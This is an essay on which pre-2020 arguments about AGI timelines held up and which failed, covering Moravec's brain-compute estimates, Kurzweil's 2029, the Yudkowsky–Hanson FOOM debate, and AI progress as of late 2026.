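# Which pre-2020 arguments about AGI timelines held up and which failed

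## What a timeline argument is and how to grade one before AGI arrives

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people do. Researchers have published forecasts of its arrival since the 1950s. Some only named a year, while others gave a timeline argument, a chain of reasoning from premises about the brain, the price of computing or the state of the science to a claim about when or how soon AGI would arrive. Although AGI itself remains in dispute, enough time has passed to check many of the assumptions behind the best-known arguments from before 2020.

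### Where the dates come from

Some timeline arguments treat a biological brain as proof of what intelligence requires. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced old forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes one from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1962 Good reasoned that a small lizard is held back mainly by its small brain. If engineers could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense. He guessed 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

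Arguments from compute trends extrapolate the growth in computing power per dollar, which was steady for decades, to estimate the year in which an affordable machine will reach a chosen level. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this in 1988 and got 2010, one of the earlier entries in the online list *Timeline of AI timelines*. The method needs a target, so forecasters often combine it with arguments from biology, using an estimate of the brain's computing power as the level to reach.

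Other forecasters argued from missing insights. They thought hardware was irrelevant because nobody yet knew what to program. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told a reporter in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs. He jokingly put the requirement at "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins to come first, and his estimate was correspondingly wide, at five to 500 years. The Manhattan Project part of the joke reflects a separate argument, from the size of the project. If AGI takes an effort on the scale of the atomic bomb, it cannot arrive until a government or very rich company commits to one, and a small group working quietly will not build it first.

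The last kind of timeline argument appeals to expert opinion. In a 1972 survey, which Muehlhauser also reproduces, 67 British and American computer scientists said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% answered within 20 years, 32% between 20 and 50 years, and 42% more than 50 years. An appeal to expert opinion has no mechanism of its own and depends on the experts' reasoning, which they may never have written down.

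### The vocabulary

Most of the progress that has tested these arguments came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are deep-learning systems that learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge quantities of text.

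The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of steps per second. Estimates of the brain's power are usually in FLOP/s, because they describe how fast a machine must run to keep up with a person. Training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into making one model, is measured in FLOP. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a hundred days performs nearly 10²² FLOP. A forecaster who says that computers have "matched the brain" is comparing speeds, which leaves open how much training the machine would need before it could use that speed well.

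Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets researchers reach a given result with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by that gain in efficiency. If the largest training run grows tenfold while methods become four times as efficient, effective compute grows fortyfold. A scaling law is a measured pattern in which a model's error on its training task, such as guessing the next word, falls predictably as compute, data and model size grow. In the simplest form, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same fraction, so if one such step removes 10% of the error, two steps remove 19%. Deriving a date for AGI from a scaling law also requires an assumption about which abilities appear at which level of error, and that assumption has usually been the weak point of the argument.

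With these terms a bare argument from compute trends comes down to one division. Let R be the training compute that AGI requires, C the compute of today's largest run, and g the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) by which the largest run grows each year. Then

years until AGI = (log₁₀ R − log₁₀ C) / g

Researchers can estimate C and g from records of past models, but they have no such record for R. If g is 0.5, an error of three orders of magnitude in R moves the date by six years. Serious estimates of R have differed by much more than three orders of magnitude.

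### Premises, mechanism and date

A forecast can get the date right for the wrong reasons, so the date alone is not enough to grade it. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2030, and that the largest training run in 2000 used 10¹⁸ FLOP. In 2000, Ann predicts that AGI will need 10²⁴ FLOP and that the largest run will grow tenfold every five years. Six tenfold steps take thirty years, so she correctly forecasts 2030. But the largest run actually grows tenfold every two and a half years, and the first AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP. Ann underestimated the requirement by a factor of a million and expected each tenfold increase to take twice as long as it did, and her date is right only because these errors cancel.

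Ben, writing in the same year, believes that AGI built with the methods of 2000 would take 10³⁴ FLOP, and that the largest run will grow tenfold every two and a half years. Both beliefs are true. He calculates that the required sixteen tenfold increases will take forty years, so he forecasts AGI in 2040. His forecast is ten years late because he leaves out algorithmic progress, which cuts the required compute by a factor of 10,000 by 2030.

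Ben is clearly the one to consult about the next technology, but grading only the dates would lead people to consult Ann instead. A timeline argument therefore needs separate verdicts on its premises (what the forecaster assumed), its mechanism (what the forecaster said would drive progress, such as cheaper chips, a new theory or a vast project) and its date.

The case also shows how grading can begin before AGI exists. In Ann and Ben's world, the largest run passed 10²⁴ FLOP in 2015, fifteen years ahead of Ann's schedule. She thought AGI needed no more compute than that, yet no AGI appeared. This would have badly surprised anyone who believed Ann but seemed unremarkable to anyone who believed Ben. Real arguments can be graded the same way, by asking which of two rival views would have left its believers less surprised by what happened. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of a debate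 that began in 2008 over how suddenly AI would improve, scores the debaters this way.

The test has two weaknesses. It requires a rival view for comparison, and almost anyone can look good against the right rival. It is also too lenient on vague forecasts. Nothing that happens before 2477 can contradict McCarthy's range of five to 500 years, so he deserves little credit for the range being consistent with events so far.

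### What would count as AGI

Whether a predicted date was right depends on what the forecaster meant by AGI, and the term has never had one meaning. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese business outlet, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, but hardly anyone noticed. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed it again a few years later to a group of researchers who wanted a title for a book. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, as described in 吴's *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026). DeepMind grades systems on five levels by performance and generality. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns something new.

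These standards conflicted openly in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Even on a single benchmark, Astra's score depended on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, and Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The organization behind the benchmark had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

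Researchers still disagree about what counts as AGI. Musser interviewed two of them in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google had argued in 2023, together with Peter Norvig, that language models were already general, if not very good, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn. A forecast of AGI by 2023 is therefore right by Agüera y Arcas's standard but wrong by Bach's. It is fairest to judge each forecast by the definition the forecaster gave at the time, and to treat a missing definition as a fault in the forecast.

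### The state of AI in December 2026

AI has advanced furthest in areas where a computer can check the answer. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software verifies every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A week before the release, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz 2026). In October, OpenAI had published results on 372 of some 4,000 open problems it gave a model. By the company's own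 count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27% (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026, *On mass-produced math*). For software, the usual measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian 2026) defines it as the time people need for tasks that an AI completes with 50% probability. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026) reported from METR's latest update that the best models had reached about a working week by November, and that the figure was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

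Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. The time horizon itself may overstate what models can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that at an 80% success rate the extrapolated task lengths were 33 and 41 times too long. AI is weaker still at physical robotics,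 though the evidence is thin. The evaluations of Astra that AGI Society lists, from browsing to cybersecurity, all take place on a screen, whereas older proposals for testing general intelligence included the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. On this evidence, no public system yet meets the standard in OpenAI's charter, though people who prefer a looser definition can reasonably say that AGI is already here.

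### How far eight cases go

The record consists of eight arguments, chosen in 2026 with hindsight. This favors arguments that now look prophetic or foolish, because people remember those and tend to forget a sensible paper that turned out half right. Eight is also too few for statistics, and the forecasters were not independent. They read each other's work, and several reused the same estimates of the brain, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. A well-known collection of individual AI forecasts has a similar problem. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

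One of the eight falls just outside the period. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated her report on AI timelines in 2020. It is included because it is the fullest version of a much older argument, which Good sketched and Moravec plotted as a curve, and because Cotra gave explicit probabilities where earlier writers gave single guesses.

As of December 2026, some of the forecast dates can't be marked right or wrong because they haven't arrived. Legg's forecast centers on 2028, and Cotra's central estimate is decades later. But the premises and mechanisms behind these forecasts can already be assessed, because they implied claims about the years before those dates.

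## Hans Moravec: AI once computers match the brain

Hans Moravec spent his career building robots that steer by sight, first at Stanford and then at Carnegie Mellon University. In the 1970s his programs took several minutes to process each camera image, and he concluded that the computers were too slow. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he calculated the brain's computing speed and argued that AI would arrive once computers matched it. This is the best-known timeline argument based on computing power.

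### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec (1989) sets out the calculation in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book. It starts with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it better than any other large part of the nervous system and roboticists had already written programs that did similar work. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each signals about ten times a second whether one patch of the image contains a feature such as an edge or something moving. That makes ten million results a second. A computer-vision program needed at least 100 instructions per result, so a computer would have to execute 10⁹ instructions a second to do a retina's work. The Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer, ran at about that speed.

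Next Moravec needed a multiplier. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. He picked a compromise of 10,000:

10⁶ fibers × 10 results a second × 100 instructions × 10⁴ = 10¹³ instructions a second

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone, which raised the figure to 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did work that would take a general-purpose computer about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or one thirtieth of the new figure. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check adds little support, because nobody had measured that fraction and a tenth or a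 thousandth would have sounded just as reasonable.

The weak step in Moravec's argument is extrapolating from the retina to the whole brain. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that the retina is a flat, highly optimized structure and may be a poor guide to the dense three-dimensional network of the cortex. He roughly estimated that groups of cortical cells exchange 10¹⁶ signals a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that he would gladly use another part of the brain if anyone had a program that did the same job as that part.

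*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the most thorough later estimate. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, and his preferred method is to count the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he thinks a neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%.

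Carlsmith also examined Moravec's method in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, such as anticipating movement and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells seem to need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain. Scaling those networks up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain, but Carlsmith gives this estimate little weight because the networks may be doing far more arithmetic than the task requires.

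Moravec's two figures therefore sit at or near the bottom of the range that Carlsmith found most plausible, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. That is a respectable result for such a simple calculation, but the range is very wide. If the price of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years, as Moravec assumed in 1988, the top of the range would become affordable about 27 years after the bottom.

### The falling price of computing

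Moravec plotted how much computing power a dollar had bought since 1900 and extended the line. His target of 10¹³ was 10,000 times the power of a Cray 2 and about a million times that of a desktop computer. *Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The 2030 date follows from his rate of improvement, at which a millionfold gain takes forty years. The supercomputer date is too early at that rate. Supercomputers already cost $10 million or more, so they needed the full 10,000-fold gain, which takes 27 years and points to about 2015.

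Computing improved faster than that. Moravec (2004) reported in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ by the early 2000s, and that Virginia Tech had just done the same for about $6 million by wiring together 1,100 Apple computers. Consumer hardware was early too. Nvidia's GTX 1080 Ti, a video-game graphics card released in 2017 at $699, had a peak speed of about 1.1 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. The company's RTX 5090 met the later paper's target in January 2025, reaching about 10¹⁴ at $1,999, or roughly $1,000 in 1998 money. Peak FLOP/s overstates what a chip achieves in practice, and these prices exclude the computer a graphics card needs. But Moravec had allowed until 2030, so his premise about price held up comfortably over an extrapolation of more than thirty years.

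AI made no remarkable progress when supercomputers reached the threshold. In March 2004, the best entry in a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, from Moravec's university, got stuck after about seven miles. By the time a $699 card reached it too, neural networks could sort photographs into a thousand categories about as accurately as people, but they clearly weren't general intelligence. The 10¹⁴ card arrived when language models could already write working software and discuss almost any subject, so the 1998 figure marks the period of rapid progress much better than the 1988 one.

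One of Moravec's economic premises failed badly. He argued in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to make "one ersatz-human" when millions of real ones were available, so AI research would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing cost about $1,000. But AI companies became the main buyers of the world's largest computers. In the same paper, Moravec observed that a robot's learning, unlike an animal's, can be copied from one machine to another. That is why the premise failed, since a company that can sell the same trained system to millions of customers can afford to spend billions on making it.

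### What year Moravec predicted

People still disagree about which year Moravec named. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), which attacks biology-based forecasts in general, has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for about 2010. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that this was uncharitable and that he took Moravec to mean some time between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars. The writer Gwern Branwen argued from the 1998 paper that Moravec had given a date only for cheap hardware, which he thought was needed before serious research could begin. Yudkowsky countered that Moravec may have changed his argument in the decade before that paper, after watching his earlier prediction become less likely.

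The texts support Christiano and Gwern. Christiano found the sentence behind the 2010 claim in the book. It gives a date only for "the 10 teraops required for a humanlike computer" (10¹³ operations a second), and only if the trend continued. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, skimmed the book and found a passage predicting that the robot working beside people in half a century will reason far better than they do and have senses about as good. In the 1989 article, Moravec dates the hardware first and then considers the software separately. He expected the AI industry to be selling "superb intellectual capabilities" by 2030, and thought that joining these to robots could take many more years. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he predicted robots that reason between 2030 and 2040, and robots able to replace people in every essential task after 2050. At the end of the decade, in *Rise of the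 Robots*, he predicted a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040.

Yudkowsky's version matches what Moravec wrote when he was younger. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), Moravec estimated that the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, was about a million times too slow for human equivalence. He thought a million dollars would buy enough power within ten years, making human equivalence possible "perhaps by the next decade". That forecast was wrong about both hardware and AI. In 2004 Moravec remembered the ten-year figure as depending on an effort like the Apollo program and a few billion dollars, which makes the forecast seem more reasonable than it does in the 1978 text.

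| Written | Speed needed | When hardware would reach it | When human-level machines would come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–78 | a million PDP-10s | in ten years, for $1 million | perhaps the 1980s |
| 1988–89 | 10¹³ a second | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | around 2040 |
| 1991 | 10¹³ a second | in under fifty years | 2030–2040 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ a second | home computers before 2030 | by about 2050 |
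| 1999 | 10¹⁴ a second | in 30 or 40 years | by 2040 |

Gwern's defense goes slightly too far, because Moravec treated hardware as more than a precondition. In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his next book, Moravec (1998) wrote that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. His main evidence was what he called the big freeze. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, moved to ever cheaper machines and stayed at about a million instructions a second. Once their computers began to improve in the 1990s, so did programs that read text, recognized speech and drove cars. He thought software had kept pace with hardware all along and would continue to do so.

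Moravec's mature forecast, for around 2040, can't be judged yet. So far AI has moved ahead of his schedule in reasoning and fallen behind it in robotics. He expected that by 2010 human-sized robots with minds like a lizard's would dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage, but households still don't have them. His predicted order of events looks more accurate. He pictured human skills as a landscape under a rising flood, with theorem proving and chess in the foothills and locomotion and hand-eye coordination among the peaks. A computer has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is still a serious test for a robot.

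He was less accurate about what the software would be. In 1989 he compared neural networks to slugs, and he expected the reasoning part of a robot's mind to develop from theorem provers and expert systems (programs that apply rules written down by specialists). Language models came from neural networks instead. By 1998 he had noticed that learned programs overtook hand-written ones as computers got faster, and something close to this later happened on a much larger scale. But he still thought that designs more specialized than neural networks would suit robots better.

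### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the argument to a much larger audience. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a figure he reached by scaling up simulations of particular brain regions and rounding up to be safe. He predicted human-level AI by 2029, judged by the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding version of the test by 2029. Supercomputers reached 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 2011, again without any sign of AGI.

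Kurzweil knew that hardware alone would not be enough, and he devoted a chapter to software. He proposed reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that because scanners were improving exponentially, engineers would soon see how each brain region worked and copy its methods. Very little of today's AI was developed that way. Language models learned from text, and their designers borrowed little from the brain beyond the old idea of an artificial neuron. Kurzweil was therefore mostly wrong about how AI would be developed, even if his date turns out to be right.

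Kurzweil has never moved the date, and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). With three years to go, it looks far less eccentric than it did in 2005. How much credit he deserves depends partly on his hundreds of other predictions. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, had volunteers grade the ones Kurzweil published in 1999. They judged roughly half of those for 2009 correct, but more than half of those for 2019 false. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks back at his own failure to foresee the AI boom and lists Kurzweil among the few who did foresee it. He adds that Kurzweil's dates had seemed too absurdly precise to come from any sound method. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, commented under the same post that Kurzweil's forecasts often seemed to rest on little more than a belief in exponential curves, yet had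 proved more accurate than his own.

Norvig's discomfort is reasonable. Others who started from brain estimates and computing trends predicted similar dates. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. If AGI arrives around 2030, these forecasters will have done better than those who refused to extrapolate at all, even though nearly everything they said about the software was wrong.

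### Running a mind and training one

The best early objection came from John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford. McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"*, doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster. He also argued that a slow computer can do anything a fast one can, given enough time. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, to process one picture as fully as a person does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if vision required only computing power, he should have been able to show one picture that a machine had completely understood.

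He couldn't, because nobody had the program. The same was true of the Virginia Tech machine in 2004, and GPT-3 later showed how much more computation it can take to create a program than to run it. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. It performs about two operations per parameter for each word fragment it produces, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. On paper, a machine doing 10¹³ FLOP/s could have run it at almost thirty fragments a second, faster than anyone talks. But training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have taken the same machine about a thousand years.

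That gap is normal for deep learning. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that uses 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took 10¹⁹, a billion times as much, to train. A brain estimate in FLOP/s covers only running a mind that evolution and childhood have already prepared, which is why Ajeya Cotra's later forecast used training compute instead. Moravec partly anticipated this. In 1998 he suggested that factories would train robots on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside them. A machine sustaining a thousand times his brain figure, or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, would train GPT-3 in 36 days. The largest later models have used more than a thousand times as much training compute as GPT-3, so his ratio was too small, but he was right that training would take much more computing power than running the trained system.

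Moravec was also right, though for a reason he didn't give, when he argued with the economist Robin Hanson that computing power was AI's bottleneck. Moravec's examples of progress in step with hardware were chess, vision and speech. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed to be limited by computing power. They had chosen problems limited by knowledge, where someone would have to encode vast numbers of facts and faster chips would not obviously help. Moravec conceded that intelligence needed terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but insisted that computing power was still "the pacing factor for AI". Hanson's objection looked strong for about fifteen years. Then deep learning turned problems limited by knowledge into problems limited by computing power, because a network that trains on enough text picks up the facts by itself, and that training requires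 computing power.

Better hardware is still not enough on its own. Old methods often stop improving however much computing they get, and nobody expects a 1960s chatbot to rival GPT-3 on a faster machine. Chess allows a fairer comparison. Christiano described experiments in which modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning more than a thousandfold. Software mattered far more for reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old programs could hardly get there on any hardware.

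Matching the brain is also not strictly necessary. Carlsmith compares his project to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but gives little indication of how few a better engineer would need. Chess programs show how large the saving can be. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster's results while examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second. At Moravec's rate of 16,000 instructions per position, that is about 3 × 10⁸ instructions a second, a third of what he had allowed for a single retina.

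## The Yudkowsky–Hanson debate: insight against computing power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, used to repeat Moravec's dates for human-equivalent hardware. By 2008 he thought they meant little, because anyone who wasn't copying the brain might need far less computing power than the brain uses. He believed that building AI required understanding intelligence, and that faster chips would not supply that understanding. Robin Hanson, the economist who had argued with Moravec ten years earlier, thought AI would progress as most technologies do, through cheaper hardware, accumulated knowledge and thousands of small improvements rather than a sudden large advance in understanding.

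Yudkowsky and Hanson debated on their shared blog in 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Both debates appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves its own design so fast that it overtakes everyone else within weeks. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10% (p. 26). This is a different question from when AGI will arrive, but to argue about it, both men had to say what progress in AI consists of, and much of what they said can now be checked.

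Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century (p. 25), but neither named a year. Yudkowsky said of the timing, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either" (p. 682).

### Ten insights

Yudkowsky's best argument was that the human genome is too small to specify a very complicated brain design. The genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it apparently junk, and its roughly 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body. The brain is therefore unlikely to rest on a thousand separate deep principles (p. 444). He also pointed to chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours about five million years ago. That is too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery, yet no chimpanzee does science (p. 448). A modest change in design had apparently produced an enormous gain in ability.

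He then compared what cognitive science already understood with what it didn't, and guessed that about ten more discoveries the size of Judea Pearl's mathematical treatment of cause and effect would be enough (p. 445). Later in the conversation he spoke of "one or two" (p. 450), but there he meant the number of insights that could give an AI a decisive advantage, as language or something like it once did for humans.

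Yudkowsky thought such a mind would not need much hardware. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a thought that takes one second can involve only about a hundred sequential steps. He suspected that much of the brain's parallel activity merely compensates for this slowness (p. 266). He thought a well-designed program on a fast chip could skip that activity, and that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind roughly as capable as a person's. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it" (p. 257).

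He also answered the objection that he made all this sound too easy. He argued that building a mind is confusing but not known to be difficult, whereas we know that building a star is difficult because we know how much hydrogen it takes. The confusion, he said, might hide a problem that a few bright people could solve (pp. 465–466).

### A thousand details

Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its few most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that can be added one by one (p. 355). He argued that New York is valuable because of its content, and that a planner who laid out a better street plan in the desert would attract few residents (p. 446). He thought the same was true of minds, and that an AI that knew almost nothing would remain far behind people until it acquired what they know.

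Hanson drew his evidence partly from economics, where studies of innovation find that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Innovations that apply widely are rarer, and few things apply more widely than intelligence (p. 496). He also drew on his nine years in AI research. Veterans of the field usually thought that new architectures were nearly always old ones rearranged, and Hanson added that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power (p. 497). He also used the historical example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the key insights decades early and planned to use his tools to build better tools, but his team never became extraordinarily productive. Hanson thought it lacked the thousands of small insights that a large community of users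 accumulates (p. 10).

Hanson also read the chimpanzee evidence differently from Yudkowsky. He argued that humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on what they learned, and that culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it to build on (p. 495). If he was right, the gap between chimpanzees and people is weak evidence of how many secrets of brain design remain. The fossil record can't settle this, because language would also have needed some change in the brain.

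### Cyc and hand-coded knowledge

Their sharpest disagreement was over Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 to give computers common sense. Its staff entered facts about the world in a logical notation, and a program drew conclusions from them. Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that modified itself for a while and then ran out of improvements. He concluded that it had stalled because it knew too little.

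Hanson called the size and scope of Cyc's database "truly spectacular" and expected serious attempts at AI to import its contents, though he added that Cyc gave little cause for optimism about human-level AI anytime soon (p. 227). Yudkowsky thought the database contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing every English word in it with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do (p. 228). He argued that a chess program would play as well as before, whereas Cyc could do only some logic and a little arithmetic. Hanson replied that random symbols would ruin a person's conversation too (p. 229).

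*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the 2023 review, readily sides with Yudkowsky on this point, and it is hard to disagree. By then Cyc's owners claimed it held about 25 million statements, gathered over almost four decades, but the leading AI systems did not use them. Language models pass a version of Yudkowsky's test. They receive words as arbitrary numbers, and if engineers shuffled those numbers before training, the finished model would be just as good, because it learns what each word means from how people use it.

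But Cyc was based on two claims, that an AI needs a huge amount of knowledge and that people have to enter it by hand. Only the second has clearly failed. In 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have the wrong content or format (p. 497), but he still believed that an AI needs a huge amount of knowledge.

### Emulating a brain instead

Hanson came closest to giving a date when he discussed whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. They need good scanners, accurate models of brain cells and cheap computing, but they don't need to know why the brain is intelligent. Hanson projected that emulation would take two to six decades. Since most older AI researchers thought that programming a mind directly was many decades off, he guessed that emulation would come first (p. 26). Yudkowsky agreed that copying the brain would work eventually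 (p. 347), but expected AI to arrive sooner.

Hanson's window runs from 2028 to 2068, so his projection has not failed, but the order he expected, with brain emulation arriving before other advanced AI, looks wrong. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram is still far from a working copy. Meanwhile, language models write software and prove theorems without imitating any particular brain.

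*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Yudkowsky here but gives him only a little credit, because both men's ranges were very wide. Another reason for caution is Hanson's point that an emulation which is almost right doesn't work at all (p. 462), so a project could look hopeless until shortly before it succeeded. His reasoning about AI was weaker. He took the field's slow past progress and its veterans' pessimism at face value, and both were poor guides to what happened after 2012.

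### One architecture or many

In 2008 almost every ambitious AI project had its own design, and Yudkowsky expected this to last. He thought that even two copies of the same program, if they had separately learned what an apple is, would store that knowledge in forms the other could not read (p. 278). Improvements would be just as hard to transfer between systems. Hanson thought the variety was a sign that the field was immature. He argued that new technologies usually start with many styles and then settle on one, after which people can share parts (p. 339).

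AI did settle on a common architecture. Most leading language systems, and many image and speech systems, now use the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. It processes a passage by letting each word draw information from the other words around it. An improvement to transformers can help with translation, speech recognition and image analysis alike. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* calls Hanson the clear winner both on whether AI would settle on a common architecture and on whether improvements would carry over between systems.

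Critics of that verdict accept that methods spread but dispute that learned content does. The review's most striking example is that engineers can average the numerical parameters of two networks and get a working blend of both. Some readers pointed out that this generally works only if the networks started with the same parameters and shared their early training. Companies mostly train each new large model from scratch, which is closer to what Yudkowsky described.

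Distillation, a cruder kind of sharing in which one model learns from text that another has written, has become routine since 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its reasoning model R1, to improve smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. The models could all use ordinary language, so no one had to translate the internal representations of one network into those of another. Hanson was therefore right that AIs would learn from each other, and Yudkowsky was right that they could not easily exchange thoughts directly. The sharing of methods matters most for forecasting, because it makes the pace of progress depend on the whole field, which counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a small team pulling away on its own.

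### Computing power against algorithms

Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware" (p. 628). He allowed that a large organization might build AI on huge machines, but regarded this as a complication. He mocked several proposals, including one to raise enough money for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it (p. 346).

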